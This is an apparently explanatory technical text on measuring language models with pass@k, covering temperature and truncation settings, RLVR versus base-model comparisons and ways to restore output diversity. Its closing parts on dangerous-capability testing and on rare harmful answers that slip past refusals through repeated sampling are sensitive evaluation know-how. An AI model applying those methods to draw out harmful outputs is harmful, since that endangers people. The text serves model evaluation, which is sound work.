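Choosing and scoring a temperature on the same tasks inflates the result, because the top score is probably partly due to chance. For Mistral 7B on programming at k = 24, the best single temperature scored 0.529 on the questions used to choose it. When Orly and colleagues instead scored each question with a temperature chosen on the other questions, the score was 0.519.

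The sweep doesn't need a fine grid, since performance changes little near the peak. Using the same tasks at every temperature and comparing the results task by task matters more. Differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out, which makes it easier to see whether one temperature is really better. The bootstrap over tasks described earlier gives a margin of error for the difference between two temperatures.

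If several temperatures, including 1.0, do about equally well, 1.0 is a good choice because it samples from the distribution the model learned. If the best temperature without truncation is low, mild truncation might allow a higher one by removing the errors that accumulate in long answers. The evaluator can test this on the set-aside tasks, but should report the truncated result separately because truncation may cap it.

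Estimating how often a model succeeds in use requires the users' own settings, so this procedure is not suitable for that purpose. A temperature chosen for mathematics should not be reused for safety tests, because temperature also affects whether a model refuses a request.

A report of results should state the temperature, every truncation setting, the order in which the software applied them and the value of k used for tuning. Leaving a setting out of the request may not switch it off, because the software may have its own default.

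### When the interface limits the settings

Evaluators of commercial models may not be able to choose these settings. A provider can fix the temperature, restrict its range or apply truncation that users cannot turn off. These rules may differ between models from the same provider or change with a new version, so evaluators should check the documentation for the exact model and record the date.

To test whether a temperature setting has any effect, an evaluator can find a prompt with two possible one-token answers that the model gives about 80% and 20% of the time at $T = 1$. The odds of 4 to 1 should become $4^{1/T}$ to 1 at other temperatures, so the more common answer should appear 94% of the time at $T = 0.5$ and 67% at $T = 2$. Differences of this size are easy to see with 400 requests at each setting. A model that reasons before answering won't follow the formula exactly, but large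 changes in temperature should normally still change the mix of its responses.

If the interface returns token probabilities, the evaluator can also check for hidden truncation. A first token with a reported probability of 0.01 should begin about 10 of 1,000 responses to the same prompt. The chance that it begins none of them is about 0.00004, so if that happens, the sampler is probably removing the token or using different probabilities from those reported.

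When the temperature is fixed, an evaluator can compensate with more attempts, but may need many more. The fine-tuned model in the three-answer example would need about 3,250 attempts at $T = 1$ to match 100 attempts at $T = 2$. If hidden truncation removes the right answer, no number of attempts will produce it, and the evaluator has to change something else, such as the prompt.

An evaluator may still be able to compare the commercial model with the base model if the base model runs on software that allows any temperature. The evaluator can then lower the base model's temperature until its answer entropy matches the commercial model's. In the example, the entropies match at a temperature of about 0.336, where the base model gives the right answer with probability 0.001, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.0009. At equal temperatures, the probabilities differed by a factor of 100.

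An evaluator who can't control temperature and truncation can still report pass@k under the provider's settings. That is often the right measure of what ordinary users will get, but a failure under those settings doesn't show that the model would fail under others. A provider that wants outside evaluators to test for rare abilities should therefore give them that control, or at least tell them the settings.

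## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model over many attempts

One way to see what fine-tuning did to a model is to plot pass@k for it and its base model on the same tasks. After RLVR, the fine-tuned model nearly always leads at k = 1, but in many published comparisons the base model overtakes it as k grows. Some researchers take this as evidence that RLVR teaches a model nothing it couldn't already do. Others think the base model's successes at large k are partly luck, or that the training was too short or too narrow.

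Two groups of tasks are enough to produce a crossing. Suppose RLVR raises the success rate from 0.2 to 0.8 on 70% of a benchmark's tasks and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.002 on the other 30%:

| k | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.561 |
| 10 | 0.680 | 0.706 |
| 100 | 0.960 | 0.754 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.959 |

The base model's pass@k overtakes the fine-tuned model's at k = 12 and is 0.21 higher by k = 100. On a task in the second group, the fine-tuned model has an 82% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but it could still solve any of these tasks with enough attempts. Its pass@1,000 is almost exactly the base model's pass@100, because ten times as many attempts make up for a success rate ten times lower on these tasks.

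### Where the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and problems that combine text with images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. For programming and images, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. They sampled from every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and included no worked examples in the prompts for base models.

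The RLVR models led at small k, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Olympiad pass@1 | Olympiad pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
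|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the trained model solved about seven fewer of the 821 olympiad problems than the base model at k = 256, and scored a point higher on MATH-500. The clear loss came over the next 300 steps, when the score rose 3 points at k = 1 and fell more than 4 at k = 256. Results for other algorithms were similar to those at step 150. All six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared produced models that scored above the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, and three produced models that scored slightly above it on the olympiad problems. These results fit poorly with their summary that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark, though the curves may still cross at a larger k.

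*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports the same effect of training length in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. On two harder benchmarks, the base model's average pass@256 was 79.7%. With RLVR, it fell to 75.2% after 5 passes through the training problems and 70.6% after 20. Between the 5th and 20th passes, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

In some runs, the base model never overtakes the fine-tuned model as the number of attempts grows. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model on school word problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its success rate over 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that RLVR mostly sharpened existing knowledge, since the base model could already solve nearly all the problems.

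### How much of the gap is lower entropy

At equal temperatures, the RLVR model's output is usually less random than the base model's, which puts it at a disadvantage at large k. To test how much this matters, Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On one competition benchmark, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The RLVR model then did slightly better at large k than it had at temperature 0.6, but it still trailed the base model.

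Lower entropy therefore explains part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from problems where RLVR made a correct solution less likely relative to the wrong ones, which raising the temperature can't undo. Top-p truncation may contribute too.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues argue that everything the RLVR model can solve was already within the base model's reach, which is a stronger claim than that RLVR narrows a model. Part of their evidence is a comparison of which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems and its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

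*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines the problems that RLVR seems to fix. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed 29 school word problems before training and solved them afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on them was 0.235, so greedy decoding had made these problems look much harder than they were.

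Yue and colleagues also present evidence from perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token. Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to the model. For each of two AIME problems, they took 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the RLVR model. The base model's perplexity on the RLVR responses matched the lower part of the range for its own responses, which suggests that it could readily generate similar text.

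Two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide one unlikely token that the solution depends on. If the base model gives such a token a probability of one in a million, the token raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write that solution.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, is a useful control. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k measured. Pass@k can therefore reveal a gain in what a model can solve, which makes the lack of such a gain after RLVR more informative.

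### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses on a much larger scale, with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 on most others. They define a model's empirical support as the correct answers whose probability is high enough to turn up within the sampling budget. In practice, this means sorting problems by which of the two models solved them at least once:

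| RLVR model | Both | Only RLVR (gained) | Only base (lost) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains in these six models and the other two they tested. But some problems would count as gained or lost even if training had changed nothing. If both models have a success rate of 0.0001 on a problem, each has a 56% chance of solving it within 8,192 attempts. The problem then has a 25% chance of counting as gained and the same chance of counting as lost.

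Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so comparing the two columns tests for a net change. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are far more uneven than chance would explain. For AceReason-14B, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 23 about 1% of the time. The counts for Phi-4 and OLMo are compatible with no net change. The losses are also modest compared with the number of problems still solved. ProRL, for example, kept 93% of the problems that its base model could solve.

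Wu and colleagues compared SFT with RLVR on the same data, using six benchmarks and 256 attempts per problem. After SFT, the model solved 101 problems that the base model had missed and missed 50 that the base model had solved. After RLVR, it gained 48 and lost 112. This fits the distillation result, because example solutions can show a model methods it would rarely try by itself.

### Lucky answers

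AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a checker that looks only at the final answer will sometimes accept a guess. The chance of this is negligible at k = 1 but not at large k:

| k | Every attempt is a uniform guess | One attempt in ten is a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 256 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 9.7% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 56% |

A base model whose wrong answers vary widely will hit the right answer by luck more often than a fine-tuned model that keeps repeating the same mistake, even though models don't guess uniformly. RLVR could therefore lower pass@k just by removing these lucky hits.

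Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the example of a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and put its centre in the wrong place, but still arrived at the correct answer of 480.

They propose CoT-Pass@K to exclude such cases. Under this metric, an attempt succeeds only if the model's answer and the reasoning it writes beforehand, called its chain of thought (CoT), are both correct. The usual estimator applies, but $c$ counts only the samples that meet this standard.

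Another language model judged each chain of thought three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, its RLVR version. When only answers counted, the base model caught up with and passed the RLVR model, as in earlier work. Under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires valid reasoning, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and another competition set, where the base model could reach correct solutions by valid reasoning given enough attempts. On Minerva, RLVR brought no improvement.

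Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for correct answers can improve the reasoning behind them. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a correct answer after sound reasoning and $\beta$ the probability after flawed reasoning. If $\alpha > \beta$, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average and flawed reasoning a negative one. For example, if 20% of responses contain sound reasoning, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average advantage is +1.31 for sound reasoning and −0.33 for flawed reasoning.

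The argument applies to problems that the model already sometimes solves, so it doesn't show that RLVR can help it solve new ones. Training also doesn't remove all flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model's success rate reached nearly 1 on some problems, but even on these, typically only about 0.7 of its correct answers had sound reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Among school word problems with an accuracy below 5%, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it answered correctly, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed the problems that were easiest to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one unclear case. Lucky guesses evidently can't explain the crossing of the pass@k curves on word problems, but there are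 too few AIME cases to tell whether they explain it there.

If the automatic judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, the base model probably benefits more, so the true gap would be wider than the measured one. If the judge rejects valid solutions that skip steps, the measured gap could be too wide, since its instructions count missing steps as a fault and the base model's responses are on average less than a third as long as DAPO-32B's. Wen and colleagues checked some of the disputed cases by hand and agreed with the judge, but each AIME set has only 30 problems.

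Programming should be a cleaner test, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, but the results conflict here too. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing as in mathematics, while Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-7B stayed ahead of its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench up to k = 1,024. Wu and colleagues tested the same pair on two versions with 2,048 attempts and found no lead. AceReason scored 62.5% against the base model's 62.8% on one, and 63.4% against 64.1% on the other. The base model may catch up between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or the two groups' settings may have differed in a way that matters.

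### Longer and broader training

ProRL's developers tried to show that RLVR can go beyond the base model if it runs for long enough. They suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before any real exploration began. They trained on puzzles as well as mathematics, and used looser clipping, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model to keep entropy from collapsing. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers reported new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

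The counts above test this claim directly, and four of ProRL's authors also worked on them. Version 2 gained 12 more problems than version 1 but also lost 12 more. The clearest gains came on puzzles such as colouring a graph with 20 vertices, but the base model did better on others, such as counting the legs in a group of animals.

Wu and colleagues give two explanations for the gains. In some puzzles, the base model could already handle the separate steps but rarely combined them. In others, the checker rejected its answers because they were in the wrong format, such as a palindrome written with spaces between the letters. After Wu and colleagues made the checker more tolerant, ProRL's results on these puzzles differed from those its developers had reported.

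*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* makes a better case for real gains. It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that RLVR made some of them solvable, mostly early in training. Losses on other problems then built up and hid these gains in the average. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on an olympiad benchmark, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 16 problems and lost 24 by step 60, but gained only 5 and lost 61 by step 300.

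Choosing problems because the base model failed on them makes the next model tested look better than it is. If the base model's success rate on a problem is 0.005 per attempt, it fails all 256 attempts 28% of the time, yet a fresh batch of 256 would contain a success 72% of the time. The evaluator should therefore sample the base model again and count only what the RLVR model solves beyond what the base model solves in the new sample. The study analyses this noise separately, and it also includes an experiment that avoids the selection problem. Training only on problems where all eight sampled responses had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. With no correct responses to reinforce, training could only make wrong ones less likely. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

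*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects 181 school-level competition problems that at least one of a range of open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The paper tests each RLVR model on the problems its base model failed, so any success counts as a gain. The RLVR models, including ProRL, performed poorly. If anything, this method overstates gains, because a base model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts and might well succeed in the next 1,024. The poor results are therefore fairly strong evidence against large gains from the RLVR methods of 2025, at least in small models.

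### When sharpening amounts to a new ability

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length, so making each step more reliable can let a model solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.6. The model can do every step, but its success rate on the whole problem is 0.00004 and its pass@256 is below 1%, so the problem would seem unsolvable. If training raises the probability per step to 0.9, the success rate becomes 0.12 and pass@256 is practically 1.

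A formal argument also supports a limit. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it in a survey of the debate, if the base model never produces a correct answer, this kind of training has nothing to reinforce and can't make progress. This is true when the success rate is exactly zero on every training problem. But real success rates are very low rather than zero, and training on easier problems can raise them on harder ones because all problems share the same network.

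The evidence so far suggests that RLVR in open models mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. Long runs tend to lose more rare solutions than they gain, but RLVR does add some, and measurements have not established that the base model sets a hard upper limit.

### Reading a crossing

A crossing shows that probability has moved away from some solutions, but not that the model has lost the underlying ability. If $n$ attempts all fail, the success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is 0.012 for 256 attempts and 0.0004 for 8,192. A model that fails a problem 256 times may therefore still have a 1% success rate on it.

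Before arguing that an ability is gone, an evaluator would have to try to bring it back. Besides trying other temperatures and prompts, the evaluator can give the model the opening steps of a correct solution and see whether it finishes, or fine-tune it briefly on similar problems. A quick recovery would suggest that the model still had the ability, although fine-tuning can also teach something new.

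For the same reason, a collapsed model's pass@k is a lower bound on what someone could get the model to do. Other settings or further training may raise the score, and if they lower it, that person can go back to the original model and settings. The estimated pass@k may exceed the true value, so the evaluator should use the lower end of the confidence interval and exclude answers that were correct by luck.

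Anyone with access to the base model can use it to get a second lower bound. In the counts above, ProRL solved 2,436 of 3,404 problems. Together, ProRL and its base model solved 2,611, though with twice as many attempts.

### Tests of dangerous capability

These distinctions matter most when the ability is dangerous, such as helping to carry out a cyberattack. If the finished model never succeeds in 100 attempts, its developer should also test the base model or an earlier checkpoint, which might succeed several times. If the developer plans to publish the weights, others will be able to fine-tune the model, so the tests should include fine-tuning.

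The relevant k depends on whether the person misusing the model can recognise a success. Someone who can check each attempt automatically, for instance by running a program, can make thousands of attempts and benefit from rare successes. Someone who can't tell good instructions from bad ones effectively has one attempt. In the example at the start of this section, the base model is more capable for the first person, with a pass@100 of 0.96 against the fine-tuned model's 0.75. For the second person, who relies on a single attempt, the fine-tuned model is nearly four times as likely to succeed.

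Testing the base model therefore supplements testing the finished model but can't replace it. A low score for a base model is also weak evidence of safety, because base models often ignore instructions or answer in a form the checker can't parse. For a finished model, a low score may reflect refusals more than a lack of ability.

None of the comparisons above involved dangerous tasks. They used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Larger commercial models may behave differently, since they start from stronger base models and may go through far more reinforcement learning. Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, could solve in two attempts, so the limits of small open models clearly don't apply to commercial models. But this doesn't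 show how much of the difference comes from RLVR. Measuring that would require the base versions of those models, which outside evaluators can test only if the developer gives them access.

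## Restoring diversity when temperature is not enough

Temperature divides the gaps between logits, and fine-tuning can make those gaps too large for any temperature an evaluator could use to restore diversity. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Over 200 separate requests at temperature 1, it answered A almost every time. On some of their tasks, the top token's logit was more than 14 above the next one. Turning a gap of 14 into odds of 7 to 3 takes a temperature of $14/\ln(7/3)$, about 17, and the API allows at most 2.

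The evaluator then has to change the prompt, the weights or the training, which produces a different system from the one under test. If the changed system succeeds, that is evidence that the original model has a latent ability, one that rarely appears in its outputs, but it does not measure how often that ability would appear in ordinary use.

### How much decoding methods waste

A collapsed model spends most of its k attempts repeating one answer. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, estimated what this costs. They worked out how often each final answer occurs, whatever reasoning led to it, and counted a problem as solved if the right answer was among the k most common. They compared this with ordinary sampling on school word problems, using the best temperature between 0.8 and 1.8 and the best of three cutoffs for each truncation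 rule:

| Method | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 0.565 | 0.666 | 0.760 |
| Top-k | 0.563 | 0.666 | 0.756 |
| Top-p | 0.566 | 0.668 | 0.757 |
| Min-p | 0.566 | 0.668 | 0.760 |
| k most common answers | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.901 |

Each figure is the best over several SFT checkpoints of a small model. The appendix lists the model as Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the main text gives the same results for Gemma 2 2B. Adding truncation improved results very little over temperature alone, and all four methods scored 0.14 to 0.20 below the last row. A temperature below 0.8 might have narrowed the gap slightly at k = 2.

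The result in the last row takes more than k samples to produce, because the most common answers have to be found first. Dang and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem to find them. Any answer among the eight most common must have appeared in those samples, so 100 ordinary attempts solve at least as many problems as the eight chosen guesses. The gap therefore reflects wasted attempts rather than abilities that ordinary sampling could never reach.

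It can also miss rare abilities. In the earlier three-answer example, the fine-tuned model gives the right answer with probability 0.0009. That answer ranks second, so a list of the model's two most likely answers would include it. But 100 samples contain it only 9% of the time, and an evaluator can't rank an answer they haven't seen.

### Averaging early and late checkpoints

Dang and colleagues found that pass@k for larger k peaked early in SFT while pass@1 kept rising. Their remedy is to average the two models' weights, number by number:

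$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac{1}{2} w_{\text{late}}$$

Dang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B for ten epochs and averaged later checkpoints with the one from the end of the first epoch. On school word problems, the averaged model's pass@1 and pass@k both kept rising with further training. No ordinary SFT checkpoint matched the final averaged model's pass@k at any of four temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6. The paper plots these gains without listing the values. On competition mathematics, where a reward model or a majority vote picked one answer from several attempts, the averaged model did 5–7% better than the final SFT checkpoint.

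They explain the advantage over temperature through the spread of success rates across problems. If $\bar p$ is the average success rate, the benchmark's failure rate with two attempts is exactly

$$1 - \text{pass@}2 = (1 - \bar p)^2 + \text{Var}(p)$$

Long SFT raised $\bar p$ but pushed individual success rates towards 0 and 1, which increased the variance. A temperature of 1.5 reduced the variance but also lowered $\bar p$. Averaging the weights raised $\bar p$ and reduced the variance. For more than two attempts, $\bar p$ and the variance give only an upper limit on pass@k. The formula also doesn't explain why averaging the weights has this effect.

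Jang and colleagues offer some independent support. They added $\alpha$ times the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights to the base model. They then measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and the distribution they had requested, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. In a Qwen2.5 model, the distance rose from 0.20 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.46 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.52 at $\alpha = 1.25$. In an OLMo 2 model, it rose less, from 0.24 to 0.32 and 0.41. Sharpness therefore seems to grow steadily with the size of the update, and applying only part of the update removes some of it.

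Averaging takes almost no compute, but it requires the weights of both checkpoints. The evaluator should choose the mixing proportion on held-out tasks, as with temperature. The averaged model may also lose some of the late checkpoint's refusals or formatting habits, so a higher score can have causes other than restored variety.

### Hints and reworded prompts

An evaluator who has no access to the weights can still vary the prompt. Suppose one of ten hints gives a model a 0.2 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the other nine give it no chance. If all 100 attempts use the same randomly chosen hint, the model solves the problem about 10% of the time. If each hint is used for ten attempts, it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The average success rate per attempt is 0.02 in both cases.

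Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, observed something similar. With 128 attempts per problem, going from one hint to ten raised pass@128 from 22.7% to 39.8%, while pass@1 barely changed. Their main test used 1,000 hard mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed in all of 128 earlier attempts. They then made 128 new attempts on each problem with different prompts:

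| Prompt | pass@128 |
|---|---|
| Problem alone | 19.0% |
| Ten fixed, general hints | 22.6% |
| Hints written for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Hints from an untrained 7B model | 28.9% |
| Hints from an untrained 32B model | 33.8% |
| Hints from a 7B model trained to write them | 39.2% |

Writing the hints added less than 0.3% to the computation for 128 attempts. Training the hint writer took a lot of computation, because each update needed 1,024 graded answers per problem.

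The set contains only problems on which the plain prompt had failed, which favours every row except the first. This could account for the small gains from general and mismatched hints. It is less likely to explain the 15-point gap between mismatched and matching hints, since both were new prompts. An evaluator should also run both the plain and new prompts on an unselected set, and count the problems solved with the plain prompt but not with the new one.

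*Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) reports that up to eight deterministic solution attempts, including greedy decoding, solved some mathematics problems on which six random samples had all failed. Eight more random samples might have solved some of these problems too. If each sample has a 20% chance of solving a problem, six samples will all fail 26% of the time, and eight more would solve it 83% of the time.

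A new prompting method can also seem to improve results only because the baseline was weak. Labiad and colleagues retested GuidedSampling, an earlier hint method whose original comparison used temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.5 for plain sampling. When they raised these settings to 1.0 and 0.95 for both methods, hints lowered pass@50 in 24 of 25 pairings of hint writer and solver. Evaluators should therefore tune temperature and truncation for the plain prompt before crediting a new prompt with a gain.

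Hints can also give away part of the solution. Labiad and colleagues found the correct answer in only 0.44% of the trained model's hints, but a hint can supply the key idea without the answer. A success is then due to both the hint writer and the solver. Rewording the question or reordering its options avoids this problem. Jang and colleagues did both when simulating opinion surveys and reduced the error against real survey results by 21%.

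### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model for several responses, each with a stated probability, instead of one. A model typically answers "tell me a joke" with the most familiar joke, but when asked for five jokes it typically lists different ones.

The method grew out of an account of why preference training narrows a model. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find a response more helpful if a base model found its wording more probable. If the reward includes $\alpha$ times the log probability under the starting model $\pi_0$, the optimum of training with a KL penalty becomes

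$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is now the true quality of the response. Among equally good responses, this is the starting distribution at a lower temperature. With $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2 and the equivalent temperature is 0.5. Raising the temperature could undo this exactly if it applied to whole responses, but samplers apply it to single tokens, where it also lets in errors.

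Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling by having successive checkpoints of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems. They scored diversity by using a separate embedding model to measure how much the responses differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. After preference training, the score was 10.8% with ordinary requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

More varied poems aren't evidence of a higher pass@k, which depends on solving tasks. Quality can also drop, as it did for GPT-4.1, whose poems became more diverse while their average quality score fell from 68.6 to 63.7. Asking for probabilities may also add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to questions with many valid answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o found 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87.2%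 when the same request also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

The results are easy to misread in two ways:

- Answers in one list depend on each other, so the pass@k estimator doesn't apply to them individually. The evaluator should treat each list as one attempt that succeeds if it contains a right answer, and compare $m$ lists of five with $5m$ ordinary samples.
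- The stated probabilities don't predict what the model will do. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that requested one draw at a time, and the answers missed the target distribution by an average distance of 0.43 to 0.52. When they asked the same model to describe the distribution, the distance was 0.03. A model can therefore put the probability of an answer at 30% and almost never give it.

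### Earlier models and light fine-tuning

If the weights are available, the easiest check is to sample an earlier checkpoint or the base model. In the experiment by Chen, Raventós and colleagues described earlier, the first checkpoint solved far more problems in 256 attempts than the last did. An earlier model may lack skills that later training added, so its failures are weak evidence about the later model.

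Light fine-tuning on a few examples can bring out an ability that the model rarely uses, but it can also teach a new one. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,000 synthetic mathematics questions. Two larger models wrote the questions, and Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It rose to 37.5% with questions from a multi-turn form of verbalized sampling, but fell to 30.6% with questions from ordinary requests.

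The gain could come from skills the small models already had or from methods in the larger model's solutions. Using only correct solutions that the tested model wrote itself would reduce this ambiguity, but the model must already have at least a few successes. A poor choice of examples can also hide an ability, as the fall to 30.6% suggests, so a failed attempt is not strong evidence that the model lacks it.

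### Preserving entropy during training

Developers can try to prevent the collapse by discarding or down-weighting tokens with positive advantages, or by loosening the clipping limit. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues described earlier, both changes left the model with more entropy.

Both methods require a new training run, and more entropy doesn't guarantee more solved tasks. In mathematics, training that only penalised wrong answers gave a higher pass@64 than training that only rewarded right ones, but it gave a lower pass@64 in coding and instruction following.

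These methods also work better before a collapse than after one. Dang and colleagues prove this for a simplified problem with several equally good answers and one bad answer. Without a KL penalty, GRPO eventually puts all its probability on a single good answer. With the penalty, REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, can converge only to a distribution that keeps the good answers in their starting proportions, so it can't restore variety that the starting model lacks. In their experiments, reinforcement learning from an averaged checkpoint reached a higher pass@1 with less data than from either an early or a late SFT checkpoint.

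### Training on pass@k itself

Ordinary RLVR rewards the average success rate, so it keeps updating the model on tasks it already solves most of the time. A developer who wants at least one success in k attempts can train on pass@k instead, which multiplies each task's gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, the same factor that determined the best temperature for k attempts.

At k = 8, the factor is 5.6 for a task with $p = 0.05$ and less than one millionth for a task with $p = 0.9$. Training therefore concentrates on hard tasks and does little to make the model even more confident on easy ones.

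On any single task, a small step that raises pass@k also raises pass@1, because pass@k increases with the single-attempt success rate. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two can conflict across tasks. Tasks share weights, so an update that helps a hard task may harm an easy one. Suppose an update raises one task's success rate from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowers another's from 0.90 to 0.87. Average pass@1 falls from 0.475 to 0.470, but average pass@8 rises from 0.668 to 0.720 because the easy task is still almost certain to succeed within eight attempts.

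Barakat and colleagues observed this in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that had already been through instruction tuning. They trained it on pass@8 in five separate runs of 500 steps, each with 2,000 problems, and tested it on 500 other problems with 32 samples each:

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
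| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The last column compares the directions of the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients. A negative value means that a small step towards higher pass@8 lowers pass@1. Over the whole run, pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of 0.49. The changes are relative to the starting model, so they don't show what equally long training on pass@1 would have achieved.

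The conflict arises only if improving the hard tasks tends to harm the others, and Barakat and colleagues recommend checking for this before training. Like ordinary RLVR, training on pass@k needs some successes to learn from.

An evaluator who receives a model trained this way should measure pass@1 separately. The model in this experiment became more likely to solve a problem within eight attempts but less likely to solve it in one.

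## Estimating how often a model gives a rare harmful answer

Safety training makes a model refuse many harmful requests with probability near 1. Suppose a model refuses a particular request with probability 0.9999 and gives a harmful answer otherwise. Greedy decoding always returns the refusal, and 100 samples have a 99% chance of containing no harmful answer. The entropy over the two outcomes is 0.001 nats. But if users send the request a million times, they will get about 100 harmful answers.

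### Ten thousand samples per request

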